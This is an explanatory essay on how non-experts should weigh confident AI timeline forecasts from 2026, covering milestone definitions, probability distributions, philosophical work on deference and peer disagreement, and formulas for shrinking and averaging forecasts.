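# Deferring to confident AI timeline forecasts that come with little published analysis

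## AI timeline forecasts and the question of whom to believe

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect, either as a probability distribution or as a summary of one. Executives at AI companies, academics and full-time forecasters make these forecasts, and other people rely on them for long-term decisions. For example, a student choosing between a six-year doctorate and a job needs some view of how different the world will be in six years, and a civil servant drafting rules that take four years to come into force needs a similar view of the world in four years.

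Published forecasts of AI progress give dates that are hard to reconcile. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work was 2050. Both groups know far more about AI than most readers do. Some forecasters publish models that a reader can open and alter. Others publish thinly argued forecasts, which have no model, data or chain of argument that a reader could check. Some of these forecasters work at the companies that build AI.

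People who cannot settle the question of AI timelines on their own have to decide when a confident forecast should change their view, and how much a lack of published analysis should count against it. They face the same problem when a forecaster is confident that little will happen before 2060. In both cases, they need to know what the forecaster is claiming.

### Milestones

Two forecasters who name different years may not disagree, because they may be predicting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI as capable as humans across tasks. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Surveys of researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

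None of these terms has a precise boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can tell when they are well below or well above the cloud, but they can't name the minute they entered it. Similarly, the concept of AGI is useful for planning when AGI is still far off, but less useful once AI is near the boundary. Ord thinks AI has already reached that stage. A piece in *Nature* that February argued that existing systems count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he accepts that the matter is debatable.

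The definition of a milestone matters more when the forecast date is close. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, estimates that for someone whose forecast is a few years out, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" the median. To define full automation of AI research, Cotra imagines that the leading company fires all its technical staff. AI has automated the work if the company's rate of progress on relevant benchmarks then falls by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra calls arbitrary. A far weaker milestone, "adequacy", requires only that AI make progress without people, however slowly.

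Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use a series of increasingly demanding tests of this kind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Even within this group, the definitions have changed in wording. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* described the superhuman researcher as a system that does the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies.

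These are all abilities, and someone making plans may care more about effects. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people measure when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of a capability, a change in the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, and the death of everyone. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, the student could accept a date of 2027 for the superhuman researcher and still expect a job market in 2032.

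### Reading a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, publishes full probability distributions for his timeline forecasts. A good worked example is the one he held in early 2026 for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord reports the main figures.

Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. These numbers are consistent because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, so the probability rises steeply from the present to a peak and then declines over decades. His median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

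Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. The current term, which ends in January 2029, received 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms 24%. An official who planned only for the most likely term would cover about a third of the probability. Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. He suggests that a policymaker shown these figures would sum them up as "no idea when it will happen", which he thinks is closer to the truth than "four years".

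Confusion between mode and median has already caused trouble. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many outlets had reported the story as a precise prediction. When the group revised its dates, newspapers presented the change as an expert's retreat. The AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in this coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

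### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Several prominent forecasters restated their views during 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did so in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for holding longer timelines, debated Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November. The host summarised their positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

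| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 | January 2025 | Forethought |
| Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI", a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two more | June 2026 | Amodei |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | Early 2026 | Forethought |
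| Kokotajlo and five co-authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years away | Early 2026 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Cited in early 2026 | Forethought |
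| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | Patel |
| Panel of experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel of superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

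Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel's milestone is more demanding than its one-line version suggests. The AI has to be on commercial sale, has to win on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. More than half of the panelists must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. With quartiles of 2039 and 2065, multiplication gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An unconditional median would therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because each figure is a median over many people's answers.)

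In early 2025, Amodei gave years and added that AI of this kind would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". His June 2026 essay gives another year or two, meaning mid-2027 to mid-2028, but makes the forecast conditional on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable with more computing power. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wishes they were more precise and came with intermediate predictions that people could test sooner.

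The largest shift in forecasts came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The November update, written after METR's report, gave the unanimous view that one was likely in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but kept the chance for 2027 below 50%, and objected that anyone whose mind was changed by METR's report should have changed it months earlier. The expert panel had given its answers half a year before the report appeared.

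Kokotajlo and Erdil also answered the same question, which allows a better comparison than their medians for different milestones. Asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that this is not a huge gap and that a serious plan is needed at either probability. The civil servant whose rules take effect in 2030 has to take the possibility seriously whichever of them is right, even though Erdil's median for full automation is 14 years away.

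### Four meanings of "confident"

Eli Lifland, commenting as elifland, listed six things that people may mean when they call a forecaster overconfident, ranging from a probability too far from 50% to an arrogant manner. Lifland asked critics to specify which they meant. Four meanings of confidence matter for timelines.

Kokotajlo now puts a high probability on a near date. Someone who is 95% confident that no such AI will exist by 2040 takes at least as strong a position in the other direction, even if it sounds cautious.

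A forecast can be narrow even when it puts the date far off. Someone whose 80% interval ran from 2044 to 2050 would give the next few years almost no chance, but would be claiming to know the date far more precisely than Kokotajlo did in early 2026, when his interval covered more than two decades. Lifland points out that every distribution gives a low probability to some range of years. A critic who calls a distribution overconfident should therefore name the range.

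A forecast can sound more confident than its stated probabilities. The November update is subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, but it gives a 35–65% probability of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. It also includes a warning that it was written quickly and may contain modelling errors. A listener can adopt a stated probability directly, but has to guess whether a phrase such as "almost certainly" means 90% or 99%.

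Finally, a confident person may be unwilling to revise. In August the AI Futures Project's dates had barely changed, yet Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved, meaning that they expected new information to change their views less. Within three months, new information changed their views a great deal. From METR's report they inferred an AI-driven speed-up to which even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given ("as large as this or larger") less than a 4% chance. Precise numbers can also rest on unstable views. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians between those of two of its authors, then withdrew the comparison after more thought and remarked that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

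### Missing analysis and unpublished analysis

When a forecast comes without a published argument, readers cannot tell whether the forecaster has one. The forecaster may have done no analysis and be repeating a date heard from colleagues, or may work at an AI company and have spent months studying internal results they cannot discuss.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the following years that held up well, and he promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him, and he had limited freedom to speculate in public while he worked there, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The sequel appeared only after he left. An outsider would have seen little new argument from him during those years, but would have been wrong to conclude that he had stopped thinking about AI timelines.

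METR's report is a more recent, partial case. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It found that a combined score on many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version omits the specific evidence for that judgement, so outsiders cannot check it. The AI Futures Project's November forecast comes with several published models, but it has the same gap because METR's report was its largest single source of evidence.

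Published forecasts also involve judgement. The *Takeoff Forecast* explains its milestones and method at length, but states that it had to include intuition because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. When a model is published, readers can find where it relies on intuition.

### Deference and independent impressions

Deference means moving one's probability towards another person's because that person holds it, not because one has checked an argument for it. A student who defers might say, "My median is 2038 because that is Toby Ord's, and I haven't examined his reasons."

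An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, setting aside others' disagreement. The student might say, "From the trends I have looked at, I would guess 2045." An all-things-considered view also takes account of what other people think. The student might then say, "My own guess is 2045, but several people who know more expect it sooner, so I am planning around 2038."

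Many reports of AI timelines don't separate people's own estimates from those they took from someone else. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, suggests that probably only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline have formed their own view. It recommends naming the source, as in the example of someone who spent 30 minutes putting their own numbers into another researcher's model, got a median of 2030, and says they don't know whether the model's assumptions hold. Without such labels, a listener who hears 2030 from ten acquaintances may count ten pieces of evidence when nine of the ten took the date from the same person.

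Specialists also defer. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives is that some company researchers the authors respect kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the authors expected. The authors gave these claims little weight because many other researchers expect it later, but wrote that they do "count for something".

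## When another person's probability should replace your own

Complete deference has a simple mathematical form. A reader treats someone as an expert on a question if the reader would adopt that person's probability, whatever it turned out to be:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x

A reader who fully defers to an expert about an event, such as "AGI arrives by 2030", adopts the expert's probability as their own. The reader moves to 70% if the expert's probability is 70%, and to 15% if it is 15%.

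The rule also limits what someone can believe before hearing the expert's answer. Suppose a student thinks the expert is equally likely to say 20% or 60%. If the student would accept either answer, their own probability should already be 40%, the average of the two. A student who starts at 10% and claims to be ready to accept either answer has inconsistent beliefs.

Few people deserve enough trust that you should adopt their probability whatever it is. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says he would match his weather forecaster's 60% for rain, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. People who say they defer to a forecaster on AI timelines usually have a similar limit. They might accept a median of 2030 or 2040 from Kokotajlo, but not a median of next Tuesday, so they are also relying on their own view of which dates are plausible.

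### Information and judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for trusting an expert. A "database expert" has more information than other people, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what given information implies. One person can be both, but an AI company employee who has seen unreleased results may be a poor judge of what they mean, and a superforecaster may judge well using only public information.

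With a database expert, the main thing to check is whether their information includes the reader's own. If it does, and they reason well, the reader can take their number as it stands. An analyst expert may lack something the reader knows, and then the reader should ask what the expert would say after learning it. Elga gives the formula for this case:

P(A | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(A | X)

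X is the reader's extra information. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that a listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is in the same position as that forecaster, because its members answered before METR's report on Anthropic came out. In December, even a reader who trusts the panel's judgement completely should guess the median its members would give after studying METR's report, rather than adopt their 2050 median.

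### Correcting an overconfident forecaster

A forecaster can have excellent information and still be too sure of what it shows. Ignoring such a person wastes the information, but copying their number means copying the overconfidence. A reader can instead shrink the forecast, using log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. The correction is:

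logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ is the one the reader should use. The number b sets how much of the forecaster's confidence the reader keeps, from all of it at b = 1 to none at b = 0, where the reader learns nothing from the forecast. The number a shifts every forecast in the same direction, which helps correct for a forecaster who habitually names dates that are too early or too late.

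If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2030, the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the corrected log-odds are 1.10, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 75%. A milder correction of b = 0.8 gives 85%, and a severe one of b = 0.2 gives 61%.

With a = 0, however, the formula pulls every forecast towards 50%, and a reader may have no reason to treat 50% as neutral. A student who would have said 20% before hearing the forecast should shrink it towards 20% instead, by setting a to (1 − b) · logit(20%), which is −0.69 when b is 0.5. The forecaster's 90% then becomes 60%, which is still three times the student's original probability. If a confident sceptic says 10% by 2030, and the student gives that forecast the same weight, the corrected figure is 14%.

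A meteorologist's b can be estimated from thousands of past forecasts. Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so for AI timelines b has to be estimated from the forecaster's shorter-range predictions, or from how well confident people generally do on hard questions. Most readers will have to use a range of values. In the student's case, any b between 0.3 and 0.8 gives a probability between about 42% and 81%.

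The discount for overconfidence affects which decisions the student should let the forecaster make. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to use their probabilities instead of one's own for any decision. Suppose the student would leave a doctorate only if the chance of AGI by 2030 were above 80%. The student would leave if they used the forecaster's 90% but stay if they used the corrected 60%, so they shouldn't hand over this decision. For a choice that depends on whether the chance is above 50%, the student would do better with the forecaster's number than with their own initial 20%, because the corrected 60% is also above 50%.

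Dorst and colleagues developed their proposal because the standard rule fails when experts doubt themselves. For example, a forecaster might be only 80% sure of being the best judge of AI timelines. A reader who supposes that this forecaster is the best judge has to be certain of it within that supposition, so the reader can't also adopt all of the forecaster's opinions, which include being only 80% sure of it.

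A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak, using a case with two possible worlds. In each world, the expert gives only 20% probability to the world they are in. Someone who is evenly split between the two worlds satisfies the repaired rule, yet would lose every bet by following the expert. The test about decisions excludes this expert but can still allow deference to one who admits some self-doubt, such as a forecaster who says "I could easily be wrong about this." Dorst and colleagues also prove that a person defers in this sense exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure.

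### When equals disagree

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both studied AI timelines for years, and neither has an obvious reason to treat the other as a better judge. Philosophers call people in this position epistemic peers and disagree about what peers should do when their conclusions differ.

Elga defends the equal weight view. Before working through a question, a person may think that they and someone else would be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. An actual disagreement should then leave that person 50% confident of being right. Elga's argument uses two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement. After many disagreements, that friend could conclude that they were the better judge without checking anything except their own opinions, which Elga calls absurd. Christensen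 (2019) similarly concludes in *Epistemology of disagreement* that the disagreement of other competent inquirers often requires a person to be much less confident.

In the simplest version of the view, two people who disagree about a probability should both adopt the average of their estimates. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If we treat Kokotajlo's estimate as 50%, both would move to 35%.

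Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference throws away the evidence the two people started with. Suppose they have the same data, which strongly favour one answer, and only one of them reads the data correctly. Under the equal weight view, both end up in the middle regardless of what the data showed. Kelly sees no reason why their opinions alone should determine the answer, because opinions and data are evidence in the same way. A forecaster's belief that it will rain is useful because such beliefs tend to go with rain, and the same is true of an instrument reading.

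Kelly argues that even the person who is right should take the other's opinion into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The proof is still valid, but the mathematician should become less confident, because nobody can be certain of having reasoned correctly. Under Kelly's Total Evidence View, a person weighs the original evidence together with the evidence of other people's opinions, and the balance between them varies from case to case. A proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts, but the opinions of enough peers who judged independently can outweigh almost anything else.

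The evidence about AI timelines is much weaker than a proof, because it consists of trends that may not continue and comparisons with earlier technologies that may not apply. Even on Kelly's view, then, a specialist should move their forecast considerably towards those of capable people who disagree. The dispute between Elga and Kelly matters less for outsiders. Kelly accepts that someone whose only relevant knowledge is how opinion divides among a group of peers should give each opinion equal weight. A civil servant who hasn't studied the trends and can't tell which specialists are better is nearly in that position.

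Elga's own defense of the equal weight view gives specialists a way to avoid splitting the difference. If the view applied to every dispute between intelligent people, nobody could hold a firm opinion on anything controversial. Elga replies that in messy disputes people rarely count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either.

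Someone who expects AGI soon may also believe that benchmark scores predict usefulness at work, that AI can speed up its own development, and that shortages of chips or power won't hold back progress. A person who rejects all three claims will not consider that forecaster equally likely to be right about timelines. Elga accepts that, in practice, people will defer most to those who already agree with them on related questions. This may be reasonable for each person, but it lets two groups of forecasters read each other's work for years without changing their forecasts much. A newcomer with no settled views on those questions doesn't have this reason to dismiss either group.

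Many defenders of conciliationism, the view that peers who disagree should move towards each other's beliefs, rely on a principle called Independence. It says that when you decide how much someone's disagreement should count, you may not rely on the reasoning that led to your own belief. Erdil, for example, couldn't mark Kokotajlo down as a poor judge merely because Kokotajlo's dates look too early to him. *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary*, a critical paper, grants that anyone who accepts Independence will plausibly have to accept conciliationism. Justin (2025) defends conciliationism against a decade of severe criticism in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

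### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people will assign the same probability to an event if they meet three conditions. They must start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They must update on their evidence by the rules of probability. And their resulting probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

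The two people never have to share their evidence, because each person's probability reflects the evidence behind it. Suppose Kokotajlo says 50%, and Erdil, after taking this into account, barely moves from 20%. Kokotajlo can infer that Erdil has strong reasons to expect delay, and should lower his own number. Erdil can then learn from how far Kokotajlo moved. If they meet Aumann's conditions and keep exchanging numbers, they will converge. Confidentiality at AI companies would not prevent this, since a researcher could convey the strength of secret results by stating a probability.

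Kokotajlo and Erdil debated at length in November 2026 and still gave different answers, so at least one condition for agreement failed. The most doubtful condition is the common prior. Forecasters from machine learning, economics, history and other fields start with different views of how often a technology transforms the world within a few years, and no data settles which view they should start with.

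The assumption of common knowledge fails too, except perhaps between people who have just talked. Published medians are often months old and refer to different milestones. Some forecasters also deliberately publish a number close to their independent impression, because they worry that others will copy it and that they will then mistake the copies for new evidence. This is sensible, but the published number is then not the all-things-considered probability that Aumann's theorem is about. Finally, real forecasters don't update perfectly. Their medians can shift when they reconsider without new evidence, which never happens to Aumann's ideal reasoners.

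The theorem therefore allows forecasters to disagree, but it shows that a lasting disagreement has a cause beyond private evidence, such as different starting assumptions or a mistake in reasoning. An outsider can't tell from the disagreement alone who, if anyone, made a mistake.

### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

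Novices can't fully assess technical arguments, but Goldman thought they could still watch how each side handles objections. An expert who answers every criticism, while the opponent leaves some unanswered, gains some credibility. The AI Futures Project's published models and Kokotajlo's debate with Erdil give a novice some evidence of this kind, though the novice may end up rewarding debating skill. When a forecaster publishes only a date, the novice has no argument to watch and has to rely on Goldman's other four sources of evidence.

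Agreement from other experts is hard to interpret. Goldman pointed out that if a follower would believe whatever a leader believed, true or false, the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's own belief. Many people repeat someone else's date for AI timelines, so simply counting a forecast's supporters is misleading.

People usually judge competence by credentials, but no credential covers forecasting AI timelines. A professorship in machine learning shows that someone understands how to build AI systems, but not that they know when those systems will reach a given level. Superforecasters have proved their accuracy, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, their median forecast differed from the experts' by only three years. That agreement offers little reassurance, because many researchers inside AI companies,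 who have another kind of claim to competence, expect similar abilities much sooner.

Interests are easier for a novice to see. AI companies raise money from investors who believe that their products will soon be extraordinarily capable, so their executives gain from forecasting early dates. People who forecast late dates have interests too. A scholar who has spent years calling AI overhyped would be embarrassed if AGI arrived in 2028, and so would an independent forecaster whose reputation depends on a late date. An interest is a reason to discount what someone says, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In the shrinkage formula, it would appear mainly in a, as a bias in a known direction.

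Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because time can turn a claim only specialists understand into one that anyone can check. A novice who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. AGI hasn't arrived, so for now a novice can check only intermediate predictions, such as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following few years, and must assume that skill at making those carries over to predicting when AGI will arrive.

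Each of the five sources helps somewhat, but using any of them well takes some knowledge of the field. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that in hard cases a novice who applies his criteria won't reliably reach a better justified judgement. On AI timelines, this seems too pessimistic about interests and short-range track records, which a careful outsider can check in an afternoon, but it is about right for arguments and competence. A novice can reasonably use Goldman's sources to give some forecasters less weight, but will seldom be able to pick one forecaster and ignore the rest.

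### Broad timelines

If nobody can tell which expert is right, one response is to give some weight to every credible one. Toby Ord recommends a broad distribution for this reason in his March 2026 essay for Forethought.

Ord gives two reasons not to be confident in a narrow range of years. The first is that too many intelligent and informed people disagree. Someone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see the matter more clearly than they do, although with real peers this happens half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from other fields and have evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. The second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Ord cites a 2023 Epoch AI summary of leading estimates for transformative AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

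The argument about peers is related to the equal weight view and has the same weakness. A specialist with good reason to think the other side wrong about neighbouring questions may not count them as peers. An outsider will find the argument much harder to resist. The argument from experts' own distributions still holds, at least in part, after the changes of November 2026. Even then, the AI Futures Project gave a substantial chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would not arrive before 2028.

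People who agree that a distribution should be broad can still disagree about where its middle should be, and the breadth doesn't justify choosing a convenient date. Ord worries that government ministers who hear about the uncertainty will pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption.

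### Combining three forecasts

Ord suggests that a reader could reasonably mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The reader gives each forecaster a weight, such as one third, and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each year. Another method is to average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability. The table compares the two methods, using invented forecasts from people with early, middle and late expectations.

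| Arrival by | Early forecaster | Middle forecaster | Late forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 90% | 30% | 5% | 42% | 37% |
| 2035 | 95% | 50% | 15% | 53% | 60% |
| 2045 | 98% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 2060 | 99% | 85% | 70% | 85% | 92% |

For 2030, the three log-odds are 2.20, −0.85 and −2.94. Their average is −0.53, which converts to 37%. Both methods put the median at about 2033, but averaging the probabilities gives a wider distribution, with a 15% chance that the milestone comes after 2060, compared with 8% for averaging the log-odds. Averaging probabilities produces the breadth that Ord recommends because it treats the disagreement as uncertainty about which forecaster is right.

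The methods differ most when someone is extremely confident. If the early forecaster raises the figure for 2030 from 90% to 99%, the average of probabilities rises from 42% to 45%, while the average of log-odds rises from 37% to 57%. If the late forecaster instead lowers the figure from 5% to 0.5%, the average of probabilities falls to 40% and the average of log-odds to 21%. A forecaster who claimed complete certainty would alone determine the average of log-odds.

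An advantage of averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether the forecasters update on new evidence first or the reader updates the average. Suppose a report should double everyone's odds. Averaging log-odds gives 54% for 2030 in either order. Averaging probabilities gives 50% if the forecasters update first, but 59% if the reader updates the old average of 42%.

A reader who has good reason to trust each forecaster's confidence should prefer averaging log-odds. For AI timelines, where readers often can't check why someone says 99% instead of 90%, averaging probabilities is safer because it limits how much an unexplained claim of near-certainty can move the result. Shrinking each forecast before averaging helps with both methods, but neither corrects an error that all three forecasters share.

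### Replies to Ord

One reply to Ord is that taking other experts seriously doesn't have to make short timelines much longer. Someone might give a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Taking account of other people's views would widen this distribution and move the median somewhat later. But some of those people expect automation even sooner, so the chance of it happening in the next year or two could go up.

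Another reply is to accept Ord's probabilities but dispute what people should do about them. Suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that a month of safety work would do twice as much good if AI came early. Work aimed at early arrival then has twice the expected value of work aimed at late arrival, although the probabilities haven't changed. Safety work could do more good if AI came early for several reasons. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. Early arrival may also be more dangerous, which leaves more harm to prevent. And work designed for early arrival may be more likely to stay useful if AI comes late than work designed for late arrival would be if AI comes early.

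Ord partly agrees, and in the Forethought essay he urges governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who work professionally on AI risk already focus heavily on early arrival and may have gone too far. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time. Believing that AI is coming soon also carries a risk, because a company can use that belief as a reason to build it faster.

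These replies leave the student with two separate questions, how likely early arrival is and how much to prepare for it. Deference mainly helps with the first, and the student still has to choose whom to defer to. Choosing superforecasters means giving the most weight to accuracy on past questions, while choosing company leaders means giving the most weight to inside information. Taking the median of machine learning professors means trusting knowledge of the field, even if many of those professors have spent less than an hour thinking about dates. Even a student who picked one of six forecasters at random would first have to choose the six.

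The choice of whose forecasts to include can matter more than the method of combining them. In the table, the two averages give probabilities of arrival by 2030 that differ by five percentage points. Leaving out the late forecaster raises the average of probabilities from 42% to 60%, and leaving out the early forecaster lowers it to 18%.

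## What to infer when a confident forecaster publishes no analysis

A reader averaging AGI forecasts might include some people who publish only a date. The lack of published analysis is evidence about how they reached that date, but how strong the evidence is depends on why they published none.

### Why the analysis may be missing

The simplest explanation is that the forecaster never did an analysis. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post, accuses many people with short timelines of a "thorough lack of any evidence" and of relying on narratives, ad hoc models and mistaken arguments. The post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policy, and a forecast can fail that strict standard even if it comes with a full published model. A forecaster who has done no analysis may still have a reasonable hunch, but it deserves no more weight than the hunch of anyone else with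 similar knowledge. A few questions often reveal the lack of analysis, because someone who has thought carefully about a median of 2029 should be able to say which milestone they mean, how likely it is by 2040, and what would change their mind.

Other forecasters have good judgement that they can't easily put into words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has defended relying on such judgement, but to an observer it can look the same as stubbornness. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a critic of confident short timelines, gives an example from reproductive genetics in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). Some people object to the technology, concede that their objection fails, stay uncomfortable, and then think of another. They may be determined to oppose it whatever the arguments, or they may have a sound intuition they haven't managed to express. The same two explanations may apply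 to a forecaster who keeps the same date while one argument for it after another fails.

A person's intuition deserves weight when they have had frequent feedback on similar predictions. A researcher who helps train a new model every few months soon learns whether their guesses about the last one were right, so their hunch about the next one is some evidence, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI.

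A confidentiality agreement is a better excuse for publishing no analysis, and it probably explains much of Kokotajlo's silence while he worked at OpenAI. The unpublished analysis may be excellent, so readers can still give the forecast most of the weight they otherwise would, at least for the next year or two, where unreleased results are most informative. Such an agreement prevents forecasters from sharing their evidence, but they can usually still define a milestone, state a probability and name a public result they expect within a year. If insiders change their dates months before the public news that would justify the change, they probably had relevant private information.

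Publishing also takes time that a forecaster may prefer to spend on other work, and some people think it would be dangerous because an explanation of how AGI could arrive soon might help someone build it. In the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate that Benson-Tilsen and the researcher Abram Demski published in July 2025, one commenter defended an early peak in the probability of AGI but withheld part of the reasoning to avoid giving readers "a roadmap". Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, writing that many people had told him they had a specific picture of how AGI would arrive soon, but that their pictures could not withstand his questions. The fear of doing harm may be sincere, but withholding a weak argument also protects it from criticism. A forecaster with a strong argument could show it privately to a sceptic, who could then report whether it holds up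 without revealing the details.

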